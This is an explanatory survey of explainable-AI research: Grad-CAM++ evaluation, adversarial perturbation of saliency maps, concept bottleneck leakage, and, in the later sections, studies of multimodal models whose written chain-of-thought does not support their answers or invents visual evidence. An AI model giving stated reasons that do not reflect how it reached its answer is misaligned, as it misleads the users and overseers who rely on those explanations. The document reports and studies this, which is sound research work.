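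A broad map has no automatic advantage on deletion and insertion, because both depend only on the order in which the map ranks pixels. Deletion removes pixels in that order and tracks how fast confidence falls, while insertion adds them to an uninformative image and tracks how fast it rises. Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM on both measures on all six networks, which is better evidence for it than anything in the original masking tests. But Fake-CAM, which ranks nearly all pixels equally, scored far above Grad-CAM on insertion with VGG-16, so insertion is not reliable either. *Are objective explanatory evaluation metrics trustworthy* (2024) presents another deliberately misleading explanation, SHAPE, which outperforms both Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on the causal metrics used to judge such maps.

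Poppi and colleagues propose ADCC, the harmonic mean of three scores. The first is higher when the average drop is small, the second when the highlighted area is small, and the third, coherency, when the map stays the same after the method is run again on the masked image. A harmonic mean is close to zero if any of its parts is, so Fake-CAM, which highlights everything, scores close to zero despite perfect coherency. On ADCC, Grad-CAM++ is far ahead of Grad-CAM on VGG-16, level with it on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and about three points behind on the two ResNeXt networks. But ADCC is biased too, because it favors small explanations even when a network uses the whole scene.

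*Cluster-CAM* (2023) also reports a better average drop for Grad-CAM (17.94) than for Grad-CAM++ (18.44). Even after Fake-CAM, the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still lists average drop and average increase among the common measures of faithfulness for this family of methods.

### How a map can change when the prediction does not

Attributional robustness is the stability of an attribution when the input changes imperceptibly. Gradients can lack it even in a very simple model, such as one whose score is the larger of its two inputs. At (0.500, 0.501), the gradient is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second. At (0.501, 0.500), the score is still 0.501, but the gradient is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. A network with ReLUs is also made of linear pieces, but a huge number of them. Its score is continuous where the pieces meet, but its gradient can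 jump.

An attacker can search for these jumps, usually by looking for the small change to an image that alters the map most without changing the predicted class. In many experiments, no pixel may change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019), which Balasubramanian co-authored, shows that Grad-CAM++ is vulnerable too. In the paper's example, altering a photograph of a bird shifts its Grad-CAM++ map towards that of a different image, although the network still names the species correctly. This single example doesn't establish how often the attack works.

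Balasubramanian discussed the connection between explainability and adversarial robustness, the stability of the prediction itself, in Analytics India Magazine's *In Conversation With Vineeth N Balasubramanian, Head Of AI, IIT Hyderabad* (2021). Google had given him an award for a project on the subject. He said that if an invisible change makes a network classify a cat as an ostrich, the prediction "may have no meaningful explanation", and that this "simple intuition" suggests deeper connections between the two fields. But the network may instead have responded to a real pattern that people cannot see, in which case a faithful explanation exists but looks like noise.

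Singh and colleagues give a firmer argument. If the attributions $A_j$ of an image add up to its score $f$, then for any two images $x$ and $x'$

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le \sum_j |A_j(x)-A_j(x')|$$

So if the map barely changes, the score must barely change too. The reverse is false, as the model with two inputs shows, so making predictions robust doesn't necessarily make explanations stable.

### Training for stable maps

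The method of Singh and colleagues, ART, changes how the network is trained and leaves the attribution method alone. They prove that the gradient can change by at most twice its largest distance from the image in the surrounding neighbourhood, plus the size of the perturbation. A gradient that closely resembles the image therefore has little room to move. ART encourages this resemblance with an extra training loss:

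$$L_{\text{attr}} = \log\big(1+\exp\big(d(g^{y},x)-d(g^{*},x)\big)\big)$$

Here $g^y$ is the gradient of the correct class's score, $g^*$ is the gradient for the highest-scoring wrong class, and $d$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity with the image $x$. The loss is small when $g^y$ points in nearly the same direction as the image and $g^*$ does not. At each step, ART searches for a small change to the image that makes this loss as large as possible. It then trains the network on the changed image, using the usual classification loss plus half of $L_{\text{attr}}$.

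Singh and colleagues attacked the Integrated Gradients maps of the trained networks and measured top-k overlap, the percentage of the k highest-scoring pixels that stayed in the top k after the attack. They compared ART with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to cause mistakes.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 40.25 | 69.00 | 92.90 |
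| SVHN (house numbers) | 60.43 | 39.67 | 61.37 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 68.74 | 86.13 | 91.96 |
| Flower | 38.22 | 80.84 | 79.84 |

ART's gain over ordinary training is large on three datasets and negligible on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, ART lowered accuracy from 95.26% to 89.84%. Under an attack on the predictions, it raised accuracy from 0 to 37.58%, though adversarial training reached 44.07%.

ART's changes to the network are real, because the gradient after training is still the true gradient, but the training makes that gradient harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues gave readers reason to be suspicious of maps that look like the image, and ART is designed to produce such maps. A clear outline of a bird in an ART gradient is partly a result of the loss function, so it is weak evidence that the network uses the bird's shape to classify it.

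A test on bird photographs gave a similar result. With a ResNet-50 network, boxes drawn from gradient maps, the kind of map that ART's loss shapes, matched the bird in 82.65% of images after ART, compared with 50.2% after ordinary training. For boxes drawn from CAM maps, the figure fell slightly, from 60.37% to 58.87%.

*A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) adds that ART and similar methods do not guarantee protection against every permitted perturbation. Even if the heatmaps before and after one attack overlap closely, a better attack might still succeed.

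### When a map moves by one pixel

In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2023), Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, with Balasubramanian as last author, argue that top-k overlap is itself a flawed measure of stability. For example, the three brightest pixels in a five-by-five-pixel heatmap might form a vertical line in the second column. If a tiny change to the image moves the line to the third column, the old and new sets share no pixels, so the overlap is 0 out of 3. The overlap would also be 0 if the line had moved to the far edge.

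Their alternative, LENS, also counts near misses. Let $S$ and $T$ be the sets of top pixels before and after the change, and let $N_w(S)$ contain every pixel within $w$ rows and columns of a pixel in $S$. The two LENS scores are

$$\frac{|N_w(S)\cap T|}{k}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k}$$

With $w=1$, the line that moved by one column scores 3 out of 3 in both directions, and the line at the far edge scores 0. Both directions are needed because the new pixels might all lie near a single old one. The first score would then be perfect even though most of the old map had gone, a loss that would lower the second score.

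On ImageNet, random noise reduced the top-k overlap of Integrated Gradients to 0.31, low enough to look like a serious attack. But both LENS scores with $w=3$ were 0.85, so most of the top pixels had moved by no more than three rows and columns.

Kamath and colleagues also address maps whose top pixels are clustered together. Their procedure picks the highest-scoring pixel, excludes its neighbours, picks the next highest remaining pixel, and repeats until it has k spread-out pixels. They then calculate LENS for these "diverse" pixels.

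The table shows results for Integrated Gradients under an attack designed to reduce top-k overlap. The ranges cover the two directions of LENS. The last column shows how much of the image k neighbourhoods of that size would cover if scattered at random, a calculation that is not from the paper.

| Dataset and $w$ | Top-k overlap | LENS | LENS, diverse pixels | Random coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
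| MNIST (digits), 1 | 0.46 | 0.62–0.94 | 0.66–0.81 | 0.67 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing), 1 | 0.38 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.84–0.89 | 0.67 |
| Flower, 2 | 0.18 | 0.41–0.51 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet, 3 | 0.05 | 0.28–0.32 | 0.73–0.75 | 0.61 |

The scores for diverse pixels are much less impressive when compared with the last column. A Flower image has 16,384 pixels, and 1,000 neighbourhoods of 25 pixels contain up to 25,000. Spreading the pixels out reduces the overlap between neighbourhoods, so they cover even more than the random figure. Two unrelated maps could therefore score very high, but Kamath and colleagues report no score for unrelated maps. For these scores, the gentler measure does seem to set a lower standard.

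Plain LENS is easier to defend. By this measure, the attack on ImageNet still moved about 70% of the top pixels by more than three rows or columns, so the maps were fragile, though less so than the old measure suggested. LENS also confirms that some training methods help. Adversarial training on Flower raised top-k overlap under attack from 0.18 to 0.59 and the LENS scores from 0.41–0.51 to 0.84–0.92.

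That benefit mostly disappeared on ImageNet, where Kamath and colleagues tested adversarial training with random noise. Top-k overlap for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.26 to 0.19, and one LENS score rose only from 0.71 to 0.73, but DeepLIFT, another attribution method, improved on both measures. The connection Balasubramanian described in 2021 is therefore weaker on ImageNet, the largest dataset, than the earlier results suggested.

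LENS scores may also be too optimistic because the attacks were built to defeat top-k overlap. The researchers tried an attack aimed at LENS, but it was weaker than the top-k attacks even when measured with LENS. They conclude that a strong attack may need fundamentally different ideas.

Their survey of human viewers adds little because it measured whether the maps looked plausible, not whether they stayed the same. Participants saw a flower with two maps, one from the original image and one from an altered copy, and said whether the maps explained the image well. For the main example, the paper reports that 70.37% agreed with LENS and 29.63% with top-k overlap. But those counted as agreeing with LENS include people who thought both maps explained the image but called them dissimilar, and people who preferred the map from the altered copy. In another example, the LENS score was 0.52 instead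 of 0.93, yet the reported agreement with LENS was higher, at 81.48%.

Stability measures cannot show that a heatmap is correct, because a method that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable without explaining the model's output. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) distinguishes stability from correctness when it discusses Max-Sensitivity, which measures the largest change in a heatmap across small changes to the image.

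An unstable map may still be accurate. In the two-input model, the gradient jumps because the model switches from one input to the other. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that the usual tests blame the attribution method for weaknesses of the network. In one of their examples, faint noise made the network misclassify about half of the altered images, and slightly stronger noise raised that to 85%, though the images still looked alike. They propose comparing maps only between nearby images that receive similar scores for the predicted class. This is fairer but does not fully solve the problem, because the two points in the two-input model have identical scores and correctly receive opposite maps.

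Some researchers still compare heatmaps pixel by pixel. *FRInGe* (2026) measures Max Sensitivity with ten random perturbations per image. Under this measure, a thin line that moves by one pixel counts as much as one that moves across the picture.

### Faces

Small differences in position matter more on faces, because every face has the same parts in roughly the same arrangement. A heatmap that covers the face shows almost nothing about how a network tells two people apart. If a face fills an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 14 by 14 feature map is 16 pixels across, which may be enough to blur an eye and its eyebrow together.

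In *Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization*, John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2023) survey explanation methods for face models and examine the difficulties of adapting general-purpose ones. They report that very few visualisation methods exist specifically for faces. Their earlier paper, *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), is more critical, stating that methods designed for object recognition "do not give insightful results" on faces. It proposes a replacement that maps heatmaps onto a standard face, so that the same position always corresponds to the same facial feature.

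In a user study, John and colleagues compared their maps with those of Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, which weights feature maps without using gradients. They hid the regions each method marked as important and asked 154 people to judge the gender or expression of the partly hidden faces. The more mistakes people made, the better the method scored. The test identifies the regions that people need for the task, but a network may use other cues, such as hair or lighting, and a faithful map of that network would score badly.

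## 2021 to 2026: From explaining trained models to training models that explain

Grad-CAM++ and ACE both explain models that are already trained. In an interview with INDIAai, the Indian government's AI portal, Balasubramanian objected that this blurs accountability. The interview is undated but probably from about 2021, since he calls the AI department he had led since April 2019 "about two years old". If one team builds a model and another adds a layer to explain it, he asked, "which team do you blame" for an error? He called this "a big legal problem going forward". His solution was to "bake explainability in the model building itself". This is the idea behind ante-hoc explanation, in which a model learns to produce its explanation together with its prediction. He repeats the argument in *Toward Explainable Deep Learning*, writing that ante-hoc methods "help provide accountability to a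 model's decision".

Training a model and its explainer together makes responsibility clearer. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, but the explanation gives low income as the reason. If one supplier trained the model and explainer together, the applicant knows whom to sue. But a contract that made one supplier answerable for two separate modules would make responsibility just as clear, and the explanation would be false in both cases.

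Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, with Balasubramanian as last author, argue in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2021) that when a post-hoc explanation looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the explanation method failed or the model relied on a spurious correlation. They instead train a network to explain its predictions through concepts such as "long neck". They presented this approach at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022.

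### The 2022 framework

The framework starts with an ordinary network, a ResNet-18 in the main experiments. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, and a classifier predicts the class from that list. Sarkar and colleagues add three parts. A concept encoder converts the same list into a small set of concept scores, 10 for the CIFAR-10 dataset and 100 for ImageNet. A second classifier predicts the class from the concept scores alone. Finally, a decoder tries to redraw the image from the concept scores. Training minimises

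$$L_C(y,\tilde y) + \alpha\,L_R(x,\hat x) + \beta\,L_F(\tilde y,\tilde y_{\text{concept}})$$

The first term penalises the main classifier when its prediction $\tilde y$ differs from the true class $y$. The second penalises differences between the image $x$ and the redrawn version $\hat x$, and the third penalises disagreement between the two classifiers. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the added terms. The decoder is meant to make the concepts meaningful. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, but the images that activated a concept most strongly had no visible property in common.

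If a dataset has labelled concepts, a further term penalises wrong concept scores. If not, the researchers can rotate each image and train the network to predict the angle from the concept scores, which pushes the scores to capture the image's structure. They discard the decoder after training.

The table gives results in per cent. For the first two datasets, the earlier method is SENN, a self-explaining network. For AwA2 (animals) and CUB-200 (birds), which have labelled concepts, it is a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the class only from its concept scores.

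| Dataset | Earlier method, accuracy | Main classifier, accuracy | Concepts alone, accuracy | Agreement of the two classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.50 | 91.68 | 90.86 | 99.11 |
| ImageNet | 58.55 | 65.09 | 59.73 | 90.22 |
| AwA2 | 81.61 | 85.70 | 83.30 | 97.19 |
| CUB-200 | 64.17 | 65.28 | 62.59 | 95.87 |

The main classifier beats the earlier method on all four datasets, but it never uses the concept scores, so setting them all to zero would not change its predictions. The scores explain a second classifier, which disagrees with the main one on about one ImageNet image in ten. Even when the two agree, they may do so for different reasons. When Sarkar and colleagues set the highest concept scores to zero, the second classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.73% to 34.52%, but this did not test the main classifier. If an explanation looks wrong, a user cannot tell whether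 the concept scores are wrong or the main classifier relied on a spurious correlation.

The paper calls the accuracy of predictions made from concepts alone "faithfulness". This measures whether the concepts lead to the right answer, not whether they reflect the main classifier's computation. Even on this measure, the framework scores lower than the bottleneck model on CUB-200, although the paper reports that it does consistently better on explainability metrics.

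Concepts learned without labels also have no names, so people must work out what each one means from the images that activate it. On ImageNet, one concept responded to tigers, cheetahs and several kinds of cat. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, each of the ten concepts matched features of a single class, so explaining a "cat" prediction amounts to reporting a high score for a concept that roughly means "cat".

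### Rudin's stricter position

Sarkar and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in support of building explanation into training, but she goes further than they do. In her 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she calls for using interpretable models instead of post-hoc explanations when the stakes are high. Their 2022 framework does not do this, because its main classifier is as opaque as any other ResNet.

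In his 2022 article, Balasubramanian argues that different users need different explanations and that this calls for a "multipronged technical approach". He presents Grad-CAM++, which explains trained models, and the ante-hoc framework, which trains models to explain their predictions, as complementary.

Which position is better depends on what the user can check. A developer who suspects from a heatmap that a network identifies nurses by their hairstyles can test this by retraining it on balanced data, so even an imperfect explanation is useful. A rejected loan applicant cannot run such a test. Any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it in some cases, and the applicant cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. Rudin's rule seems safer for such decisions if an interpretable model is accurate enough.

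### Concept leakage

A concept bottleneck model looks much closer to what Rudin wants. It predicts concepts from the image and then computes the class from the concept scores, usually as a weighted sum, so the explanation is a step in the prediction. The main objection to these models is concept leakage, where a score carries information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose a model gives "yellow beak" a score of 0.91 for ducks and 0.93 for geese. Both scores indicate a yellow beak, but the classifier can use the difference to tell ducks from geese, while a user would see only that the beak mattered.

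*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found leakage in every concept score it tested. It measured how well each score could separate examples with a different concept from examples without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. All results were above 0.6 and rose to about 0.75 for a concept that the researchers left out of the model's list. According to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), even accurate concepts can leak, and the leakage is hard to notice because it does not directly harm performance.

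Newer designs have the same problem. Concept embedding models represent each concept with both a score and a list of numbers. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), a simple classifier that used those lists was 5.30 percentage points more accurate than one that used only the visible scores, and 16.34 points more accurate in a harder version of the test. The lists therefore held information about the class that the visible explanation left out.

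*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another. A concept leaks if

$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$$

that is, if the predicted concept $\hat C_i$ reveals more about the class $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does. The paper also counts bypasses, through which information reaches the prediction without passing through the concepts. The 2022 framework sends its whole prediction through such a route.

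A low leakage score does not guarantee a faithful explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.0523 for a plain bottleneck model and 0.0017 for a variant called ECBM. The variant scores low because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts. The 2022 framework might score low for the same reason.

One reply to the objection is that leakage compensates for an incomplete list of concepts. If birds differ in a way the list does not cover, a model without leakage cannot tell them apart. A hospital might reasonably prefer a model with leakage if it is more accurate. This is a good engineering reason to allow leakage, but the explanation still leaves out something the prediction depended on.

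### Logic gates and lattices

Balasubramanian's group has since worked on how concepts combine. His CV lists talks titled "Moving Beyond an Afterthought: Toward Learning via Explanations" (2024) and "Learning Beyond Prediction: Concepts, Logic, and Reasoning" (2025 and 2026). His doctoral student Deepika Vemuri leads much of this research. In *Learning Through Concepts*, a summary of her thesis, Vemuri (2026) describes concepts as potential building blocks of learning, where earlier work treated them largely as tools for interpretability.

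A weighted sum cannot express some simple rules. Arctic foxes have either white or brown fur, depending on conditions, so a model should respond to exactly one of the two. If each colour raises the sum, both together raise it further. Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025), in *LogicCBMs*, therefore insert a layer of logic gates between the concepts and the classes. Each gate takes two concept scores, $a$ and $b$, and computes a smooth version of a logical operation, so that ordinary training still works. "One or the other but not both" becomes

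$$a + b - 2ab$$

With scores of 0.9 for white and 0.1 for brown, the result is 0.82. With 0.9 for both, it is 0.18. Training selects among 16 operations for each pair of concepts, and a weighted sum of the gates' outputs gives the class.

On CUB, accuracy rose from 75.20% with a plain bottleneck model to 81.13%. Pairing the concepts at random worked as well as learning the pairs, so the researchers used random pairs. Random pairing makes the rules harder to trust as explanations. One rule describes a beach house as having a railing or being a place for reading, which may reflect which concepts happened to share a gate more than what beach houses are like. The model did recover the correct rules on artificial images, where the researchers knew them.

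Vemuri told AIhub in *Interview with Deepika Vemuri* (2026) that accuracy is no longer the only thing to optimise. Her example is a dog that a model mistakes for a cat because of its pointy ears. The new test switches off the most misleading concept and measures how much confidence in "dog" rises. On CUB, the average gain was 0.52 for LogicCBMs and 0.21 for the plain model, even though the plain model received twice as many corrections. These results show that corrections work well, which is useful to a doctor who can spot a wrong concept, but the test does not check for leakage.

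*Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) changes where in the network the concepts appear. The method arranges groups of classes in a lattice by the attributes they share. Dogs, cats and tigers share "animal" and "vertebrate", and the smaller group of cats and tigers also shares "feline". Early layers learn the general attributes and later layers the specific ones. Each stage multiplies its class scores by the probabilities from the stage before, so a class ruled out at one stage by "fur" and "whiskers" is rarely predicted at a later one. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 88.27% to 91.88%.

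The lattice paper also includes a leakage test. Vemuri and colleagues switched off 1% of the attributes at random, assuming that a model that depends on its attributes should lose accuracy. Their model's accuracy fell to 60.57% on ImageNet100 and from 79.47% to 51.06% on CIFAR100. With a hierarchy written by GPT-4, it fell much less, which they interpret as significant leakage. But their own model lost only 0.62 points on AwA2, from 92.13% to 91.51%, which by the same reasoning suggests leakage there too. The test is also ambiguous, because a small drop could mean that the remaining attributes are enough to identify the class, and a large drop could occur in a leaky model, since switching off a score also removes its leaked information.

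### Written reasoning as an explanation

Models that handle images and text can write out their reasoning before they answer, a technique called chain-of-thought. The text resembles an ante-hoc explanation in ordinary language, since the same model produces both the reasons and the answer. Two 2026 papers that Balasubramanian co-authored at Microsoft Research test this reasoning on spatial questions, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera.

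In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues tested 17 models on 13 benchmarks with and without written reasoning. Asking for reasoning lowered accuracy by 3% on average. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 62.68% to 59.68%. Seven of the eight tested versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training in reasoning scored lower than the original did when answering directly.

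The results for OpenAI's models were mixed. GPT-5 scored 69.00% with reasoning and 69.65% without, but three of the five OpenAI models did slightly better with reasoning. The title's general claim is therefore too strong for these models.

The most revealing test replaced every image with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.41% of the time when it answered directly and 43.4% when it reasoned first. GThinker, one of the specially trained models, chose it only 5.55% of the time. Another, ViGoRL, was asked about a cave and some trees. It wrote that the cave was "clearly situated at the bottom of the image" and gave coordinates.

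Training might explain part of this, because a model that has always earned rewards for picking a definite answer may avoid "cannot determine". But training cannot explain the drop in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where only the prompt changed. The cave example also shows that a model can cite visual evidence that does not exist, in the same confident style it would use for a real image.

### Training the reasons to fit

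Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, examine what happens to a model's written reasons during training. The standard method, GRPO, generates several answers to each question (five here), scores them, and makes the above-average ones more likely. The usual score rewards only a correct answer and the right format. Training with this score for 1,000 steps raised accuracy from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose reasoning did not support the answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one case, the model's reasoning supported "lamp" but it correctly answered "box", so the stated argument did not produce the answer.

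Faithful GRPO adds three requirements. The answer must follow from the text, statements about the image must be true, and any boxes the model draws around objects must match the real ones. AI judges score the first two. The method compares the five answers on each requirement separately and then combines the results:

$$\hat A = \hat A_{\text{task}} + \sum_k \lambda_k \hat A_k, \qquad \lambda_k \leftarrow \lambda_k + \eta\,(\tau_k - \bar c_k)$$

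Here $\hat A$ is how far an answer is above or below its group's average, and $\lambda_k$ is the weight of requirement $k$. The weight grows when the average score $\bar c_k$ is below the target $\tau_k$ and shrinks when it is above, at a rate set by $\eta$. The target for consistency is 95%. Only correct answers count towards the first two requirements, because otherwise the model could meet them with coherent but wrong answers.

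| Average over seven benchmarks | Standard GRPO | Faithful GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.17% | 67.16% |
| Reasoning does not support the answer | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Statements about the image that are true | 72.7% | 86.0% |

A different judge, GPT-5.4, did the final scoring, so the gain in truthful statements did not come simply from the model learning the quirks of the judge used in training. On MindCube, the hardest benchmark, about 40% of the statements were still false.

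Calling the reasoning "faithful" overstates what the consistency check can show. The check uses only the text and the answer, so reasoning that is wrong about the image passes as long as the answer follows from it. A model whose answer was fixed before it wrote a matching argument would also pass. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that the stated reasons produced the answer. Inconsistency is good evidence that they did not, and training against it may remove a useful warning sign.

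Testing whether the text produces the answer requires an intervention. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, kept a model's written reasoning fixed, without its conclusion, and swapped the image for one with the opposite answer. On a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the image, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.3 when it answered directly and 8.4 with the text held fixed, so its answer depended almost entirely on what it had written. Correcting the first spatial claim in the text made five of six open models 14 to 35 points more accurate than when they answered directly.

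In these models, the written reasons influence the answer, which the concept scores of the 2022 framework cannot do. But the reasons are often false, and they do not explain why the model wrote them. Zhang could read the correct depth order from a model's internal activations at the moment the model wrote the wrong one.

Newer commercial models behave differently. Written reasoning did not reduce the accuracy of any of the six that Zhang tested. When the swapped image contradicted their text, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon followed the image. That makes them more reliable, but the visible text is a less complete explanation of their answers, since Claude and GPT reasoned further when they answered.

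### Explanations for different users

In the 2022 article, Balasubramanian places explanation within the broader field of responsible AI. A data scientist wants an explanation that helps improve the model, a regulator wants evidence that decisions are fair, and a customer support agent needs to answer a customer's question. The 95% target in Faithful GRPO resembles the measurable standards he proposes in that article. It also shows the risk of such standards, because a model can meet the target with an explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

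He sees particular difficulties in India, where people differ widely in literacy, language, access to technology and what they expect of it. A written explanation that satisfies a regulator may be useless to a customer who cannot read it. Explainable systems also need engineers, lawyers, police and policymakers to work together, and he describes such collaboration as "nascent" in India. But he thinks the country's large workforce and growing AI skills could make it a leader in responsible AI for developing economies.

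Balasubramanian also warns that complete transparency can create security loopholes. A fraudster who knows which inputs a bank's model relies on can tailor an application to them. The bank could give the full explanation to a regulator and a shorter one to applicants, but honest applicants would also get the shorter one. This may conflict with European data protection law. Balasubramanian told INDIAai that the law lets customers sue a bank that does not explain its decisions.
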